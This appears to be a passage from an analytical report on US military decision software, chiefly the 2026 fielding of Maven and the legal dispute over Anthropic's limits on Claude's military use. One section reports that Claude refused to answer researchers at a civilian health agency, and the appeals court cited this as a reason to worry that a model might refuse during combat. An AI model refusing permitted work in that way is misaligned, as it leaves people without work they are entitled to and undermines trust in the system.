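*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that people tend to blame accidents on either the design or the user and overlook the integrators, who fit the software into an existing organisation. They may be project managers, engineers, lawyers or specialists in how people use machines. They tell developers how a headquarters works, teach officers what the output means, and plan how to shut the system down if it fails.

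The published version, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, focuses on decisions about whether to go to war, but its historical examples are broader. In 1942 the Japanese navy reused codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers discover its plan to attack Midway. The researchers argue that good integration would have included teaching users to vary the codewords. They also cite the American officials who accidentally included a journalist in a Signal chat about an attack on Yemen. The app's encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether an ordinary phone's contact list was safe for the purpose.

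These examples show how a sound tool can fail in use, but they don't establish how often integration is to blame. The definition of an integrator is also so wide that almost any problem between a tool and its users could count as an integrator's failure. Japanese officers may have known they should vary their codewords but been too busy or careless to do it.

Slow data transfers frustrated battalion analysts using DCGS-A, the Army's intelligence system. The transfers were slow because of a poor choice among the methods the software offered, and someone needed to match those methods to the way a brigade shares information.

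Integrators of decision software also have a harder job than engineers who fit an aircraft to a ship, because their failures are less obvious. Anyone can see that an aircraft has missed the deck, but if software misreads an enemy's troop movements and a government attacks first, nobody can find out what the enemy would otherwise have done. Müller and colleagues conclude that perfection is impossible in such cases. Integrators can still test the parts that have right answers, such as whether the software counted the tanks correctly.

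### Does involving users lead to better decisions?

This research gives good reasons to involve users in design, but it does not isolate how their involvement affects their decisions. The TADMUS trial compared an aid that officers had helped to shape with no aid, so the improvement may have come from the officers' advice, the designers' study of how experts think, or simply having a better display. The DASH experiments have the same limitation. The meta-analysis compares types of task, AI and experiment, but does not compare tools designed with users to tools designed without them.

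User satisfaction is a poor substitute for evidence of performance. Officers enjoyed the second TADMUS aid even though half of them failed to identify the potential threats, while the brigade that rated DCGS-A poorly in 2015 found the clues to every hidden enemy activity. A program manager who relied on users' ratings would have preferred the TADMUS result.

Adoption is no better a measure, since people may use a tool because it saves effort or because they have orders to. Users may also ask for features that don't help them. An officer might reasonably request an explanation beside every recommendation, but explanations without feedback were associated with worse results in Berger and colleagues' analysis. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs made people check the output for themselves. That takes time, so users may well dislike it.

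Users can identify problems that laboratory experiments are unlikely to reveal, such as the seating arrangements that DCGS-A's first design ignored. Such faults delay or spoil decisions even when people's trust in the tool is well calibrated. This is a strong argument for involving users, even without a controlled trial, because it is easy to see how the fault leads to a bad decision.

Involvement may also help by teaching the users who take part. The soldiers who tested Maven every few months saw it fail in bad weather and learned when to switch an algorithm off. Any improvement in their decisions could come from better software, from what they learned, or from both. To separate the two, researchers could compare those soldiers with a similar unit that received the same finished software and ordinary training of equal length. If the new unit did just as well, the benefit would come from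 the software's design. If it did much worse, the army would have to give every later user some experience of watching the software fail.

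## Fielding Maven across the US forces in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered the Maven Smart System, which the 18th Airborne Corps had shaped with its contractors, for all US forces. A senior official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The new users depend on whoever runs the software, buys it and limits its uses. During the year the Pentagon reorganised how the software was run and bought, and went to court over the limits on its uses.

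### What the letter of 9 March changed

In a letter dated 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. That status includes a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, and Feinberg argued that commanders needed the stable funding, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

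He moved oversight of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The office had 30 days to take over, according to tportal, a Croatian news site that relayed Reuters' account of the letter. The research and engineering directorate replaced the NGA as authorizing official, the role that decides whether the software and its cloud servers are secure enough to run.

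The Army got responsibility for the Maven contracts. It already had a general agreement with Palantir, signed in July 2025, that combined 75 earlier contracts and is worth up to $10 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026).

The NGA also has its own Maven program, which became a program of record in 2023 and supplies AI and cloud services. Katrina Manson, the historian of Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that the letter as written should leave that program unchanged, though she planned to check. If she is right, a soldier who sees an algorithm fail may be viewing one office's software on another office's screen and may not know which office has to fix it.

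The Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 to widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That one-year request exceeds the ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion that the department set in 2025 for Palantir's whole Maven contract until 2029. The request comes to about $15,000 for each of 100,000 users, although some of the money would pay for development and for future users.

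Emelia Probasco, who led CSET's study of the corps, thinks Maven's new program status matters mainly as a signal to the armed services that the tool will last. The services don't organise training and maintenance for a tool until they see that it will, which she says is why Maven had no formal training. But she also thinks Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and she wonders whether program status will stifle the innovation that made it popular. Both effects are plausible. A headquarters in its first month with Maven needs a course more than a new feature, while the corps that helped build the system may now wait longer for changes.

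Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. It would be a real improvement if the Pentagon published accuracy figures for Maven's algorithms.

### What say the commands had

The US military runs its operations through 11 combatant commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East. A DefenseScoop reporter asked all 11 about the change for *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Four confirmed they had received the letter. Northern Command said it was taking part in planning the transition and expected no disruption, and Transportation Command said it had no concerns. The rest gave no view or referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to comment, citing operational security.

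Northern Command therefore had some part in carrying out the order. It is unclear whether any command helped decide on the order or could have refused it. Feinberg let the research directorate adjust the timetable if a step would harm delivery of Maven to the forces, but DefenseScoop's accounts of the letter mention no such power for the commands.

Units have more say over how they use the system. They can choose which kinds of data appear on the map, and soldiers have built tools on the platform, as the 82nd Airborne's maintenance officer did. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that operational users take the process his office gives them and "reconstruct it" to improve it. If that is common, users have real control over their procedures, though they may still not know how to get an algorithm retrained.

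They need a person to call for that. By August the AI office had made Colonel Molly Solsbury Maven's program director. She was an Army intelligence officer who had served in the 82nd Airborne and in special operations. According to her official biography, CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, her job was to work with the services on experiments and on integrating the system. She could have linked units with developers, as O'Callaghan had for the corps.

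In November an anonymous source said that Solsbury no longer held the post, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespersons would not say who did. The AI office had recently become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and its redesigned website named only its top two officials. A battalion that relies on the public website does not know who runs Maven, though the commands may. The Pentagon has not said whether Maven met its September deadline.

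### Replacing "six, eight, ten" systems

Stanley said in March that Maven spared decision-makers from looking at "eight or nine systems" every day. On 8 September he said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyse data, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. According to Edwards, Stanley also said that Maven was spreading into supply, readiness and budgeting. His count is imprecise, and "replaced" could mean that the Pentagon switched the older systems off or that people stopped using them.

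A combined display spares an officer the separate searches that slowed Army analysts in Afghanistan. If she checked eight systems twice in a shift, at five minutes per check, she would spend 80 minutes, and the display might save her most of that time.

An officer also loses her fallback when a combined system replaces the older ones. The brigade that tested DCGS-A in 2015 could return to its spreadsheet when a new tool proved slow. Once the old system is gone, users can't go back to it, and the Pentagon loses that evidence of problems with the new one. Separate systems also let an officer notice when two sources disagree. On a combined display, she will see the disagreement only if the designers chose to show it rather than settle it for her.

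### Claude and two forbidden uses

Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven also contained Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict over how the military could use Claude.

The best account of the dispute is in the undisputed facts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and attacking computer networks, but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or directly see what the department did with the model.

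In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon demanded a new contract clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company out of defence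 contracts. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. By the next day, US forces were firing missiles at Iran. The department still required Anthropic to provide Claude for up to six months while the department removed the model, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

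Neither limit obviously covered Maven's ordinary work, in which an officer approves each strike. The disagreement was mainly about who could decide on future uses. Still, it put Maven at risk of losing Claude during a war, and Reuters said the model's presence could complicate the wider rollout.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

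| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

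Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. Lin pointed out that the department had kept negotiating with a company it called a threat, and was still discussing work involving Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

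The appeals judges were interpreting a broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they did not think a supplier needed bad intentions to be a risk. The majority found Hegseth's concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, people might die.

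That evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. But the majority needed to find only that Hegseth could reasonably worry about Claude failing in combat, not that it was likely to fail.

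The appeals court also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the department had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its activities involving Anthropic. It remains unclear whether anyone has removed Claude from Maven.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

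### Who should limit the software's uses?

The judges ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic but did not decide who should set limits on a tool like Claude. The argument for letting the supplier set them is that it knows the model. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and a developer may well know of a weakness that no military tester has looked for. Seventeen former national security officials backed the company in October, arguing that developers can't keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

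Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital tool. A commander in combat has no time to interpret a contract. If several suppliers set different limits, a staff might also find a task permitted on one model but forbidden on another. Anthropic's limits were also hard to police. Microsoft learned of Unit 8200's forbidden uses from a newspaper, and Anthropic had no better view of what happened on the Pentagon's networks.

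Hegseth's clause leaves the limits on use to existing law and the department. The advantage is that every supplier works under the same rules, written by officials who know the operations and answer to an elected president. But they also want their forces to adopt AI quickly, and a secretary can rewrite department policy with a memo. The department's directive on autonomous weapons barely covers staff software, so the "lawful uses" of a tool that ranks targets are very broad.

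Congress could bind the supplier, the secretary and the commander. It also has to vote on the $1.5 billion and could attach conditions to the money. If surveillance law is out of date, as Amodei says, a new law would be a better remedy than a clause in one company's contract, since a rival without the clause could do the same work. Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven was moving into areas where Congress would want more oversight. But legislation is slow, and Congress cannot determine by statute when an algorithm has stopped recognising tanks in the snow.

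Commanders can respond to that kind of problem. They know the weather, the enemy's tricks and whether civilians are nearby, and CSET's researchers want them to set when and where a tool may run. But they can use only the controls that the designers built in. Commanders are also the most likely to loosen a limit when superiors demand results, as Israeli officers reportedly did when they ran short of targets.

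No single party should hold all of these limits, because they suit different problems. Congress is best placed to ban a use outright, and commanders are best placed to decide whether a tool is working today. A contract could require the supplier to disclose every failure it knows of, which would give the military most of the benefit of the supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a veto. This would not satisfy a company with a moral objection to a use, but such a company can decline the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

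The people in the court's account of the talks are executives and senior officials. Anthropic said that its government customers had only ever praised the model's performance, but nobody appears to have asked the analysts and planners who used Claude about the two limits. They could have said how often, if ever, the limits got in the way of their work. If the limits never did, the department was fighting for a principle and for future uses, but if they often did, Anthropic had misjudged how narrow its terms were.

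### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used AI in the war and says humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026). Bloomberg reported in March that Maven was widely used in the operations. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Maven helped the military process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though it may not have struck all of them.

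None of these figures separates the targets that software found from those that planners had kept on lists for years and passed through Maven. The Israeli army's claim about its first 12,000 targets in Gaza had the same weakness. The Maven figures also don't show how many targets were correct, and even at 99% accuracy, 130 of the 13,000 would have been wrong.

Stanley's March demonstration, in which a few clicks turned a detection into a planned strike, led some viewers to conclude that AI was running the war. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it was not, and that the video gave this impression because it left out much of how people use the system. Both accounts are hard to check because the Pentagon has refused to discuss Maven's use.

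A deadly strike during the war on a school in the Iranian city of Minab raised questions about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that a human's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was about such decisions in general, and it remains unclear whether Maven, Claude or any other AI tool played a part in the strike.

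Several different mistakes can put a school on a target list. An algorithm may mislabel the building, an analyst working without AI may do the same, or an old entry may describe what the building used to be. In the last case, software could still contribute if it moved the entry to a commander so quickly that nobody looked for a recent photograph. To establish which mistake occurred, investigators would need to know who or what first proposed the target, when someone last checked it, what the approving officer saw on the screen and how long she had to decide. If Maven records each step, it could make that inquiry easier than it would have been with paper and telephone calls.

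Stanley said the war showed that the department was very good at tactical uses of data but not at tracking munitions and supply chains for a fight lasting months. Maven grew out of an artillery staff's needs, so it is unsurprising that it did more to speed up targeting than to track remaining munitions. Planners at the 18th Airborne Corps have also complained about late and inaccurate supply reports, so users and headquarters may both want better supply tracking next.

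### An Army system tried one division at a time

The Army is introducing another piece of command software more gradually. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a new platform for handling battlefield data, and the Army began trying it with a single division, the 4th Infantry, in 2025. That September, an internal Army memo rated an early prototype "very high risk" and warned that the Army could not control who saw which data, follow what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. After the press reported the memo, Army officials said they had already dealt with the weaknesses.

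The warning was embarrassing, but it came while few units depended on the software. The same kind of flaw in Maven would now affect more than 100,000 users. A former senior defence official suspects that the rush to make Maven a program of record left security flaws in it, but offered no evidence of any.

Soldiers who used NGC2 in a later exercise said AI sped up targeting by giving operators clearer data before they passed it up the chain. They found it most useful for sorting large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency citing Business Insider. Major Dave Hickox complained that many people expect AI to improve anything they apply it to, without knowing what is in it. He said his division chose more carefully where to use it, and that soldiers still had to learn how best to train and use it.

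These are the impressions of a few soldiers, with no figures for speed or mistakes. Trying the system in one division at a time lets the Army collect such figures, because it can run the same exercise in a division that has the software and one that doesn't. It can't make that comparison when every division gets a tool at once. But with the slower method, units wait longer for something useful, and each division may ask for changes that the next one dislikes.

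### NATO and the "frozen middle"

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 and declared it ready for initial operations in 2026. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military missions, can now use it, and NATO plans to extend it to the whole organisation. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of the rollout, compares Maven to a smartphone to which users can add apps from many sources.

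David says the generals and admirals support the change. He meets resistance from officers of his own rank, whom he calls the "frozen middle" and describes as wanting to "stick with the PowerPoint". He considers this attitude dangerous and wants to win them over.

He may be right about many of them. People who have spent 20 years learning one way of preparing a briefing have an obvious reason to keep it, and commanders cannot share a live map if half the staff are still making slides. But his job is to spread Maven, and the article quotes none of the officers he describes. Colonels and majors do much of a headquarters' daily work, so they are the first to find out that a new tool takes longer or omits a caveat that a slide would have included. NATO could test which explanation is right by timing the same task both ways and asking the officers who prefer slides to show what Maven gets wrong.

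### Sharing one tool among 100,000 users

The 18th Airborne Corps retains much of its influence through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Its past choices also still shape the system that everyone else receives. A supply officer who opens Maven for the first time gets software that artillery officers and their contractors developed around finding and striking targets.

Other users are less likely to get the changes they ask for because there are so many of them. Suppose one user in 100 reports a fault or asks for a change each month. With 100,000 users, that makes 3,000 requests in a 90-day cycle. If the developers can make 100 changes in that time, they can meet only one request in 30. A cell of 20 people who each made a request every month would send in 60 in the same 90 days, and the developers could deal with them all.

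Many of the 3,000 requests would be duplicates, and a fault that annoys everyone would probably get fixed sooner than when only one corps was complaining. But a fault that matters only to a small unit in the Arctic would rank low, even if it made the tool dangerous there. Whoever sorts the requests therefore has more control over Maven than anyone who sends them. In November the Pentagon would not say who was running the program.

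When the Pentagon ordered Maven for everyone, users did not automatically keep the influence the corps had over the system. They can arrange their own screens, build on the platform and rework their procedures, but no published rule gives a unit the right to get a repair, have a say in the next version or keep its previous system. The user agreement in the Pentagon's 2020 software instruction would be a suitable place for such rights. An agreement for Maven could, for example, set a deadline for answering a unit that reports a failing algorithm.
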